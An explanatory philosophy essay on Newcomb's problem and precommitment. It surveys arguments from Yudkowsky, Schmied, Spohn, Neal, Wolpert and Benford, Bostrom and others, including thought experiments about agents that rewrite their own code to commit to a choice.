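Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it would be even better not to need resoluteness, since an agent who decided the same way at every time would have nothing to be resolute against. He argues that causal decision theorists are inconsistent because they do not decide this way, and he models this charge on a familiar one.

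Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The economist Maurice Allais used a similar pair of preferences in the 1950s. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the agent must first win a lottery with a 34% chance of success. Suppose a switch determines which prize she gets if she wins, and it starts on the certain $2,400. Before the lottery, an agent with these preferences would pay a penny to set the switch to the risky prize. If she won the lottery, she would pay another penny to switch back, leaving her two pennies poorer with the switch where it started.

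Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if an agent who performs a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when she decided to perform it. In such a problem nobody can gain by deciding early, so an agent who would pay to do so must be inconsistent. Newcomb's problem appears to be time-invariant. The Predictor foresees one-boxing as reliably when the agent decides at the last minute as when she decided years ago, and she usually gets the million either way, yet a causal decision theorist would pay to decide early.

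She can reply that Allais's example is a bad model for her case, because her preferences stay the same and only what her decision can bring about changes. Yudkowsky answers that this explains where the inconsistency comes from without removing it.

He thinks evidential decision theorists have the same trouble in reverse, and devised a problem called Newcomb's Soda to show it. In a blind trial, half the subjects drink a Chocolate Soda and half a Vanilla Soda. Each soda produces an unconscious craving for ice cream of its own flavour. Subjects who drank the Chocolate Soda receive $1,000,000 at the end, whatever they eat. Subjects who eat vanilla ice cream receive an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who ate each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

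After drinking, an evidential decision theorist reasons that eating chocolate would be good evidence that she had the lucrative soda. Chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 for her and vanilla $101,000, the same figures as for one and two boxes. If she can commit to a flavour before she drinks, her commitment is no evidence about which soda the experimenters will assign her, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to commit to vanilla, although without a commitment she would choose chocolate after drinking. Causal decision theorists choose vanilla both before and after drinking.

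The evidential decision theorist can say that the two decisions differ because they carry different news. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who dismisses this excuse must also dismiss the causal decision theorist's. He put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one had first said chocolate. He admits that the sample is small, but it illustrates that people can favour one box without reasoning as evidential decision theorists do.

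The parallel between the two problems is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky has to use "the same outcome" in two senses. In Newcomb's problem, people who decide in advance to take one box end up as rich on average as people who decide at the last moment. In the Soda, people who committed themselves to vanilla in advance average $501,000, while people who pick it on the spot average $101,000. The outcome there is the same only for a particular person who has drunk a particular soda, since she gets the same money for eating vanilla no matter when she decided to.

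For a particular person in Newcomb's problem, though, the causal decision theorist will deny that timing is irrelevant. If a confirmed two-boxer had resolved early to take one box, she would probably have found the million, but if she had switched at the last moment, she would have found the box empty. Yudkowsky would say that the Predictor would have foreseen the switch, but the two sides disagree about whether that is the right way to evaluate a late change of mind. Yudkowsky acknowledges at this stage that he has not yet argued for judging time-invariance by outcomes alone.

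### Good dispositions and disastrous acts

Derek Parfit used stories about threats to argue against Gauthier's inference that if a disposition is good to have, it is rational to act on it. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell adapts one of these stories and uses it against Yudkowsky as well.

Tom has a transparent disposition to carry out his threats at any cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe sees that Tom means it and complies. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that gives him a transparent disposition to ignore threats, whatever the cost. The next day Tom sees this and leaves him alone. Later, a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him, and both die.

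Joe may well have been right to take the pill. Suppose he loses 1 by shining shoes and D by dying, and suppose Tom will certainly threaten him if he is disposed to give in. If the chance of a glitch is g, the disposition to ignore threats is better whenever g × D is less than 1. But when Tom is standing there with the bomb, Joe's options are to lose 1 or to lose D. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be desirable even if the acts it leads to are not rational.

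A defender of Gauthier could say that Joe took a good gamble and lost. Someone who bets sensibly and loses is not irrational. But a gambler who has lost cannot get his stake back, while Joe can still shine the shoes. The defender has to explain why Joe shouldn't, given that he has already benefited from his disposition on all the days when Tom left him alone.

The same disagreement appears in a dialogue in James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Rachel takes the sure $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would like to be Irene's type, but says she wants Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky thinks this concedes too much, because the Predictor requires only that Irene be someone who takes one box, so Rachel can only be envying a choice she could have made herself. Chappell replies that Rachel would like the one-boxer's disposition followed by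 the two-boxer's act, which Mackie considered the best character to have.

Chappell grants that Joe's disposition was a good one, but Schwarz doubts that the disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem is. His case, Newcomb's Revenge, has the same two boxes but a different rule for filling the opaque one. A demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It has left the opaque box empty if she would take one box there, and put in $1,000,000 if she would take both. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people disposed to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000.

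Whether one-boxing is a good disposition therefore depends on which problem the agent is more likely to face. If both predictors are right nine times in ten, the one-boxing disposition gains $799,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and loses $800,000 on average in Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz finds both problems equally far-fetched, so he sees no way to say in general which is more common.

One reader of Schwarz's post objected that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. The reader seems right about how common trust is. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with. If they do, many everyday cases are not Newcomb problems, because the agent already prefers to keep faith, given everything she cares about.

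### Which problems are a fair test

Yudkowsky needs some way to exclude cases in which an agent does badly through no fault in her reasoning, and he gives an example of such a case. A superintelligent being presents a parent with two boxes. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. The being will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. It can monitor her thoughts, so she must take A without calculating at all, even to work out that this saves the child.

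A human parent might be unable to comply, but an artificial agent with access to its own source code could rewrite itself to choose alphabetically between 7 and 8 a.m. on the day in question. In a gentler version, a Predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box A if it expects the agent to choose alphabetically. People who choose alphabetically do better here than people who weigh consequences, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is more rational. So a way of deciding is not necessarily defective just because an agent who uses it would like to replace it.

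Yudkowsky argues that the Alphabetical Box is unfair because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches her decision. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff depends only on which decision she makes or would make. More exactly, he requires that the mechanism that fixes the payoffs use, at each step, no fact about the agent except her choice in some decision that she does face, earlier or later in the problem. It is not enough that people who chose alike have so far done equally well, since that could be a coincidence.

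Newcomb's problem meets the requirement if one drops Nozick's rule against randomising. The agent's payoff then depends only on the choice the Predictor expects when it fills the box and the choice she actually makes. Her reasons are irrelevant, so someone who took one box because it came first in the alphabet would do as well as anyone. The Predictor therefore does not penalise causal decision theorists as such, which is Yudkowsky's answer to the complaint that it rewards irrationality.

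He then imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out what each possible decision would earn for an agent who makes it, and makes the one that earns most. No one can systematically beat her on decision-determined problems. CDT does equally well on a narrower class, action-determined problems, in which the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Gloria loses nothing on these, because any of them can be restated as a decision-determined problem. She also does not need to hear of Newcomb's problem before the examination, because she takes one box anyway and finds that the Predictor expected her to. A causal decision theorist who first hears of it afterwards has missed her chance to bind herself.

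Yudkowsky says he has not yet claimed that Gloria is rational. A causal decision theorist may grant that she gets rich and still regard her type as something like a useful gene that she already had when she reached the boxes. Each theory does best on its own class of problems, so calling Gloria's class the fair one means taking a side. The argument in her favour is that her class is wider and that, within it, people who make the same choices are treated the same way.

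Newcomb's Revenge falls outside that class because the demon responds to what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, a decision she may never face. Two people who make the same choice in front of the demon's boxes can get payoffs that differ by a million dollars. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on the choice the agent is facing. Schwarz says that the cases look completely analogous, but the reply is good on this point, because he has not found a problem of Gloria's kind on which she does badly.

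One-boxing is not necessarily the best disposition to have. Suppose a single, longer problem includes both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, the agent is certain to face both, and both predictors are infallible. This problem is decision-determined, because she faces every decision that the mechanism refers to. If she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, she earns $1,000,000 there and $1,000 from the demon. If she takes both, she earns $1,000 there and $1,001,000 from the demon. Taking both earns her $1,000 more in total, and Gloria would do it. So even by Yudkowsky's standard, what she should do in Newcomb's problem depends on who else will base a payoff on her choice.

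The restriction also excludes every case of successful deterrence, which is a serious loss for a theory of precommitment. When Joe's disposition works, Tom responds to what Joe would do under a threat that Tom never makes. Joe does not face that decision, so his case is not decision-determined by Yudkowsky's definition. One could widen the definition to cover decisions that the agent would face if the problem went differently. This would include Joe's case and could still exclude the demon, but the best policy would then sometimes require Joe to let himself be blown up.

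### A theory of commitment

Some of Yudkowsky's successors accept consequences of this kind. He and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates the agent's way of deciding rather than the single act. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses a case, adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill, that shows how extreme FDT's consequences can be. LessWrong is the online forum where much of this work appeared.

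The last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there if and only if it predicted that she would take the right box if she saw a bomb in the left one. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though she can see the bomb. An agent who reliably takes the left box will almost certainly find no bomb there and avoid the cleaning, which is worth a tiny risk of burning. Many philosophers regard the recommendation as a refutation of FDT, and Schwarz has called it insane.

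Schmied proposes to stop calling such recommendations rational choices. Everybody agrees that it is sometimes good to precommit, so he suggests that people commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the great commitment. Someone who has made it will refuse to pay a blackmailer who would only have threatened a person likely to pay. She will also pay the driver who rescued her from the desert because he predicted she would pay. She will even take the box with the bomb, if she can bring herself to. Decision theory would still be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory would be about "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

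The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar distinction in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which method of deciding is rational. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the best method does not always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict in ethics between judging single acts by their consequences and judging general rules by theirs.

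Schmied's proposal keeps most of FDT's practical advice without its oddest claims. But it gives up the idea that no separate act of commitment is needed, since the great commitment is such an act, only more general than hiring a guard. The proposal also works only if people can make that commitment. Schmied compares it to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, and describes it as a kind of loyalty to one's past self. He regards it as an open empirical question whether anyone would stay loyal on seeing the bomb. He himself prefers a different account, and thinks this one ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

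The great commitment also happens at a particular time. A predictor who examined someone before then would find her uncommitted, unless it could foresee that she would commit. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings. A predictor could exploit the difference only if it had predicted people's earlier selves in enough detail to tell those who would make the great commitment from those who would adopt FDT, and he finds such a predictor hard to imagine.

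## The view that the choice was settled before the prediction

A person who decides to become a one-boxer has reasons for it. She may have read an argument that impressed her, or grown up among people who kept their word even when doing so hurt them. A Predictor who knows of these influences could foresee her decision, so the influences may affect the prediction even if she decides after it is made.

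Some philosophers argue that if the Predictor can tell in advance how an agent will decide, then something in her already determines how she will decide, and we may as well call that her decision. This decision precedes the prediction no matter how late she starts thinking about the boxes, so on this view she does not need to commit herself beforehand.

### A decision that causes the forecast

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) gives a careful version of this argument in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 and accepted the usual excuse that the Predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find the excuse self-pitying. He now thinks causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up their theory.

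Spohn works with causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first influences the second. The ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem is

act → money ← forecast

The agent regards her act as something she sets, so no arrow leads into it and she assigns it no probability. Anything the act does not influence is then probabilistically independent of it. No arrow leads from the act to the forecast, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

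This graph leaves out the decision. By a decision Spohn means a whole state of mind, the beliefs and desires that end in an intention to act. He calls a graph reflexive if it includes this state, because the agent is then reflecting on the causes of her own act. Ellery Eells had already drawn such a graph in 1982, with some earlier cause behind both the forecast and the decision:

forecast ← earlier cause → decision → act

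Here the agent should still take both boxes. She knows her own state of mind, so her act tells her nothing further about the earlier cause, and therefore nothing about the forecast. Spohn removes the earlier cause and puts the decision in its place:

forecast ← decision → act

An agent making this decision influences the prediction. She does best to decide on one box, and later she simply carries out that decision.

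Spohn uses variants of a story about smoking to separate his view from EDT. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. He agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so, since abstaining will not change her genes. Now suppose the desire itself causes cancer, whether or not she smokes. A rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this second case.

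Spohn treats Kavka's toxin puzzle the same way, and his case is stronger there because the billionaire explicitly asks for an early decision. For him, being decided includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reconsider it. Such a decision to drink causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the money is worth a day's illness. The next day the agent drinks the toxin, or tries as hard as she can. Kavka would object that the prize gives her a reason to decide but no reason to drink. Spohn in effect has her weigh the decision and the drinking together, much as a resolute chooser would, so his solution is available only to people who can decide this firmly.

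To stay within CDT, Spohn also has to show that the ordinary graph, without the decision in it, favours one box. When he removes a common cause from a graph, its two effects remain correlated, and he records this with an arrow between them. Normally the arrow would run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the forecast to the act. But CDT deletes every arrow that leads into an act, so this one would disappear and taking both boxes would again be best. So he draws it from the act to the forecast. He explains that the arrow only stands in for the missing common cause and does not mean that the act causes anything in the past. A decision can have side effects before the act as well as after it, and he sees no reason to count only the later ones.

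A causal decision theorist can accept this step, since she already agrees that anyone who decides before the examination should choose one box. But she will dispute that the decision comes so early, because in the usual story the agent may not hear of the boxes until the Predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that even if the agent starts deliberating only then, she may have started deciding earlier. Most people have never considered whether there are polar bears in Africa, yet they have long had an answer ready. Similarly, the agent may discover by deliberating that she was committed to one box all along, and the Predictor may have noticed how consistently rational she was.

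Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison with polar bears does not support it much, because nearly everyone immediately gives the same answer about the bears, whereas people who think about Newcomb's problem for years still disagree and sometimes change sides. Spohn was a two-boxer for more than twenty years, so even if he was committed to one box throughout that time, a Predictor who examined him in 1990 would have had trouble detecting the commitment.

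*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes in favor of one-boxing. It adds non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal model instead of using Spohn’s reflexive graphs, and presents this approach as more intuitive.

### The golf swing

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) reach a similar causal structure by asking what it is to be rational. They hold that a person is rational if her beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together and fit the evidence, and that a decision is rational only if it fits with them. Her psychological make-up therefore shapes her choice, and through the interview with Cassandra, the oracle in the paper's story, it also shapes what goes into the box. They assume that the Predictor has not just been lucky so far. If it had, they would take both boxes too.

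They compare the final choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The follow-through cannot affect the ball, which is already in flight, but instructors insist on it. Nobody can perform the parts of a swing separately, so a golfer who does not follow through will usually not have struck the ball well. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons like a two-boxer. She thinks that once the ball has gone, she has already hit it well or badly, and that stopping her swing will spare her shoulder either way. As a result, she keeps hitting bad shots. They say the interview and the choice likewise form a single process, and the only reliable way to get the million is to be disposed to take one box and to follow through.

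Planning to stop her swing spoils the golfer's shot because she already has the plan when she starts to swing. If she intended to follow through and a friend caught the club just after she hit the ball, the ball would fly as well as if she had followed through. The comparison therefore supports what causal decision theorists already say, which is that a plan to take both boxes can do harm if the agent has it before the examination. It is less help with an agent who first hears of the boxes after the examination, since she had no earlier plan about them that could have done harm.

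Coherence by itself does not favour taking one box. The philosophy student in the Cassandra story believes that her choice cannot affect the contents, wants as much money as possible, and takes both boxes. Her beliefs and desires fit together. Viger and colleagues would say that she is wrong about what would otherwise have happened, because to take one box she would have had to be different already at the interview, and then the million would have been there. Philosophers call this reasoning backtracking, because it supposes a different act and infers a different past. Causal decision theorists hold the past fixed when they compare acts, and they will not accept the inference merely because the agent is rational.

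### Choice in a deterministic world

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher treats the choice made after the prediction as a real choice. He assumes that the world is deterministic and describes a chooser as a mechanism that considers the available acts, works out what would follow from each, and performs the one with the best result. This mechanism is useful even though the past and the laws of physics together determine which act it will perform.

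In such a world, the universe a billion years ago had some extremely complicated property if and only if a certain person raises her hand today. If she wanted the universe to have had that property, she would have a reason to raise her hand, even though doing so would cause nothing in the past. Drescher thinks that an agent can take one box for the sake of the million in the same way, and he recommends taking one box even if both boxes are transparent.

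Any view of this kind needs an account of which past facts an agent may act for the sake of. In Spohn's gene story, a person who abstains from smoking is less likely to have inherited the gene, but hardly anyone thinks this gives her a reason to abstain.

### Whether a foreseeable choice is already made

Neal rejects the idea that the agent made her decision before the prediction. He argues, against Spohn and against Viger and colleagues, that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion.

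Both could answer that a reliable Predictor foresees the reconsideration too. But people can foresee choices that nobody has made yet. A mother may know that her son will pick the chocolate cake before he has heard there will be cake. It would be odd to say that he has already decided, since he will decide when he sees the cakes.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem examines an agent who already has the traits that will later produce her decision. A causal decision theorist can agree that these traits influence the prediction, but denies that the agent is still choosing them when she stands in front of the boxes.

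### Forecasts from statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people have failed to imagine the problem concretely. In his view, how many boxes to take depends on how the Predictor makes its forecasts.

One method of prediction needs no unusual technology. The Predictor sorts people by, say, birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. Collecting the data would require some deceit, because the first subjects would have to believe in a skill that the Predictor did not yet have.

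Neal gives an example in which 80% of the population belong to a group where 5% of people take one box, and the other 20% to a group where 55% do. The Predictor always forecasts one box for the smaller group. For the larger group, it forecasts one box at random 13.9% of the time. Its forecasts are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to favour taking one box.

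There is slight evidence that such methods would work. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers about Prisoner's Dilemmas. No such program existed. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of the choices. Neal warns that this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

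Neal recommends taking both boxes when the Predictor bases its forecast on what other people did and on traits the agent had when she came in, because nothing she thinks afterwards can affect that forecast.

He supports this with what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills the opaque box for all participants if most people in the population would take one box, and for none of them otherwise. Suppose the participants know that the majority is 80% but not which choice it makes. Someone who considers herself typical will expect the million with probability 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both, so EDT recommends one box. But two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because they get the million whenever anyone does, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply here.

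An evidential decision theorist could reply that people in mostly one-boxing populations are rich, and that her own choice is her best evidence of whether she lives in one. This reply is consistent, but she can no longer point to one-boxers who are richer than two-boxers in the same population.

In 2010, John Pollock considered a related case in which a gene explains why the forecasts are accurate, and an agent can pay $500 to learn which variant she has. Pollock thinks everyone would agree that she should take both boxes once she knew, whatever the test showed. He concludes, and Neal agrees, that she should take both now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that her choice is evidence about the box only before the test, so she faces a different problem afterwards. Neal finds it irrational to pay for information that will lead to the same act either way. Ahmed's reply shows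 that EDT is consistent here, but it does not make buying the information seem more sensible.

### Forecasts from simulation

Neal thinks no set of categories could achieve an accuracy like 99.99%, because some people's choices will depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. The Predictor would have to measure the agent's brain in great detail and simulate her thinking about the boxes before filling the real ones. If functionalists are right that consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is a conscious person too. It has the same thoughts as the original, so an agent considering the boxes cannot tell which of the two she is. Lewis described prediction by replica in 1979 but, as Neal notes, did not draw this consequence.

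The dominance argument then fails. If the agent is the original, taking one box rather than both loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, deciding on one box causes the Predictor to put the million in the real box. Neal supposes that she gives the two possibilities equal probability and wants the original to do well whichever she is. Her causal gain is then

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

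So CDT recommends taking one box, and the gain does not depend on the Predictor's accuracy. Taking one box is better whenever the chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, so the probabilities do not have to be equal.

In Neal's case, the agent may literally choose before the prediction is made, because her deliberation may be part of the Predictor's examination, while the real boxes are still empty. Spohn had to locate the early decision in a commitment that the agent had never noticed, whereas Neal's simulated agent makes it consciously.

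The argument requires the simulated agent to care about more than her own fate. Otherwise her choice would make no difference to her, since the Predictor will presumably end the simulation soon afterwards. She should then choose as if she were the original, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never be sure that she is not the original. The argument also does not apply to anyone who thinks that simulations are not conscious, because she can infer that she is the original. Neal would then treat the simulation like a forecast from categories.

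Simulating a human this accurately may also be impossible. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical state, and Neal suspects that an approximate copy of some people would often choose differently from the original. An artificial intelligence running on a digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he is not sure that the right choice for it would be the same as for a human.

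Near-perfect forecasts may not always require simulation. The published work of many decision theorists shows how they are likely to choose. But if they knew that the forecast was based on that work, they could work out what was in the opaque box, and EDT too would advise them to take both boxes.

Neal allows that the agent and her simulations may choose differently. If the Predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, she does best to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998 and both boxes otherwise. This earns the original agent only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but Neal considers it enough to reject the idea that they are all one person making one choice.

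### Two games with the same payoffs

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the Predictor's forecast. One can write the joint probability of the two in either of these ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

As algebra, both are correct. The games differ in which terms each player sets.

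One-boxers use the first equation. The Predictor sets P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the agent sets P(y), the probability of each choice. If the Predictor is always right, the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she should take one box.

In the two-boxers' model, the Predictor sets P(g), the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets P(y | g), the probability of each choice given the forecast. She does not know the forecast, so she has to use the same probabilities for every forecast. Taking both boxes then earns her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever P(g) is.

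Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games are incompatible. Suppose the Predictor is right with probability α whichever choice the agent makes, where α is more than ½, and the agent takes both boxes with probability z. If her choice is independent of the forecast, the odds that she takes both must be the same after either forecast:

αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) = (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z))

When z is strictly between 0 and 1, this holds only if α is ½. Since α is more than ½, her choice can be independent of the forecast only if z is 0 or 1, meaning she is certain to make one particular choice. So if the Predictor's accuracy is fixed, the agent cannot randomise independently of the forecast. If she can randomise independently, she can change the Predictor's accuracy. They conclude that Newcomb's question has no definite answer until somebody specifies the game.

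Neither equation depends on time, so the analysis would be the same if the Predictor made its "forecast" after the choice. In that case, one-boxers would be assuming that the Predictor can observe what the agent did. Two-boxers would be assuming that the agent can hide her choice from the Predictor, which looks very strange.

Neal objects that two-boxers do not assume the forecast is independent of the choice. If it were, the Predictor would have no skill, and its skill defines the problem. A two-boxer can accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated and still use the same probability of the million for both acts. Neal quotes Lewis as insisting on this point when defining causal expected value.

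Neal's objection seems right. It leaves Wolpert and Benford with a proof that the agent cannot freely set P(y | g) while the Predictor freely sets P(g | y), but causal decision theorists never claimed that she could. They claim only that she controls her act and not the contents of the box.

### When the order of play depends on the choice

Neal's simulated agent does not know whether the boxes are already full. Nick Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) creates the same uncertainty without a simulation. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones. About half the time, the Predictor forecasts the agent's choice and fills the opaque box accordingly before she chooses. Otherwise, it waits to see what she takes and puts the million in only if she takes one box. A Metapredictor, with an excellent record of predicting both the Predictor and the agent, tells her that either she will take both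 boxes and the Predictor will move after her, or she will take one box and the Predictor has already moved.

An evidential decision theorist takes one box and expects the million. A causal decision theorist should do the opposite of whatever she expects to do. If she expects to take both boxes, she should believe that the Predictor is waiting to see what she does. Her choice will then determine whether she gets the million, so she should take one box. But if she expects to take one box, she should believe that the Predictor has already moved, so she should take both.

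CDT's recommendation undermines itself only if she is nearly certain that the Metapredictor's statement is true. Let q be her probability that the Predictor is still waiting. If it is, taking one box earns her $999,000 more than taking both. If it has already moved, taking one box earns her $1,000 less. CDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever q is above 1/1000. If she is certain that the statement is true, q equals her probability of taking both boxes, so the two options have equal expected value only when she is 99.9% sure that she will take one. If she thinks the statement has even a 1% chance of being false, q stays above 1/1000 whatever she expects to do, and CDT continues to recommend taking one box.

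## Does the counting of earlier decisions come to an end?

If an agent commits herself only after the Predictor has examined her, she should have committed sooner, but the Predictor might then have examined her sooner too. Repeating this reasoning can make it seem that nobody can ever commit early enough.

People tend to confuse three series here. The first is a series of dates, in which each commitment comes too late for some earlier examination. The second is a series of levels, because an agent can choose an act, a rule for choosing acts, or a rule for choosing rules. The third is a series of descriptions, because a full account of what the Predictor forecasts apparently has to mention the forecast itself.

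### Dates

In any particular game, the Predictor examines the agent once. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, divides the problem at the moment when the Predictor has its information, and that moment has a date even if the agent is never told it. Suppose it falls on her eighteenth birthday and she commits herself at seventeen. Perhaps someone could have foreseen this when she was ten, but that doesn't change what the Predictor finds at eighteen, so her commitment needs no earlier one to support it. If the Predictor had relied instead on what it could learn about her at ten, the examination would have taken place then, and she would have had to commit herself at nine.

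So the series of dates gets longer only if one keeps changing the game. For every date on which she might commit herself, there could be a Predictor who made its forecast earlier, but the actual Predictor usually made its forecast after at least one of those dates. The exception is a Predictor who made its forecast before she existed, as in Meacham's example, because she cannot commit herself early enough to causally affect that forecast.

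The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* discusses a similar series. If every event is caused by an earlier event, there must be infinitely many past events, which is a problem if past time is finite and the gaps between events cannot shrink forever. CDT requires only one commitment, made before the examination. If it required an earlier commitment behind every commitment, nobody could meet the requirement, because an agent's life is finite.

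An agent who was alive before the examination but heard of the boxes afterwards differs from one who did not yet exist, because she could have committed herself but had no reason to. A general resolution to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, like the one Schmied recommends, could have covered the case. If she made no such resolution, she too can no longer do anything that would causally affect the prediction.

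Waiting can be expensive even when the agent doesn't know the date of the examination. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected gain from binding rises by $8,000 for each percentage point of probability that the examination is still to come. That probability can only fall as time passes, so binding earlier is never worse. If the examination is equally likely to come at any time in the next forty years, each year of delay costs the agent $20,000.

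In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) denies that the agent has an early stage to use. He argues that only her eventual decision matters, and that the Predictor would not rely on an earlier state of her brain from which that decision might depart. Because the decision comes after the Predictor has acted, it cannot cause what the Predictor did. He compares Burgess's advice to Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death had an appointment with him that night.

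The comparison fits an agent who commits herself to one box while planning to take both. An agent who keeps her commitment is not trying to escape the forecast. Slezak also supposes that the Predictor is right 95% of the time, so decisions may sometimes depart from the state the Predictor examined.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

An agent who, after the examination, binds herself to take only one box gives up $1,000 for nothing. A better commitment would bind her to take one box if the examination came after the binding, and leave her free to take both otherwise. A program that can rewrite its own code could bind itself in this way.

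Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes a CDT agent that writes the code for a successor it expects to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the Predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the Predictor examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would do.

The reason for the exception becomes clear if one compares the programs that the agent could write. Suppose it writes one at seven o'clock. If the Predictor made its examination at six, let p be the probability that the million is already in the box. The expected payoffs are then

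| Program | Examination at six | Examination at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| Always take both | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Take one box only if the examination came after seven | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $900,000 |

The program with the exception is at least as good as either of the others in both columns. The agent holds p fixed, because nothing it writes at seven can change what the Predictor did at six. A Predictor who foresaw the exception will probably have left the box empty, so p is likely to be small. Even if the agent knows this, it has no causal reason to write a different program.

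A CDT agent would leave out the exception, and write a program that always takes one box, if the exception cost more to write than it was worth. Its worth is $1,000 multiplied by the probability of meeting a Predictor who looked before seven. The agent would be leaving it out to save effort, without having accepted that the successor can influence an earlier forecast.

Some forecasts might rest on evidence from both before and after seven o'clock. Suppose the Predictor studied the old code at six and glanced at the new code at eight. A CDT agent would then ask how much that glance could change the forecast. If writing a one-boxing program would raise the probability of the million by more than 0.001 through the glance alone, it is worth giving up the visible $1,000.

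The CDT agent needs to rewrite itself only once. According to Arbital, any further agents that its successor creates will attach the same importance to the moment when the original agent first wrote code. The successor's choices therefore depend on when that happened. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and values, but one rewrites itself on Monday and the other on Friday. If a Predictor examines both on Wednesday, the Monday agent will take one box and the Friday agent will take both.

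A causal decision theorist may find this no odder than two homeowners being covered for different fires because they bought insurance on different days. But an insurance contract names the date on which cover begins, whereas the Predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, regardless of when they became that sort of agent. The Friday agent probably loses the million because of a distinction that only the agent makes.

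### Levels

People who discuss Newcomb's problem often move from asking which act is best to asking which rule for choosing acts is best. This raises the question of which rule to use for choosing the rule. In a decision-determined problem, where the payoff depends only on which act the agent would choose, these further questions make no difference. The following proof uses Yudkowsky's definition of such problems, but the proof is not his.

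Let v(a) be the expected payoff to an agent who would choose act a. With the usual Predictor, v is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. A rule r leads to some act a(r), and since only the act affects the payoff, an agent who follows r can expect v(a(r)). As long as at least one available rule leads to each act,

maximum of v(a(r)) over all rules = maximum of v(a) over all acts

Now let m be a rule for choosing rules, which selects the rule r(m). The payoff is v(a(r(m))), and its maximum is still the same. Each extra level inserts another function inside the brackets without adding an act or changing what any act is worth, so one level is enough. The agent earns $900,000 under any rule that leads her to take one box, whether she weighs the consequences or copies her grandmother's choice.

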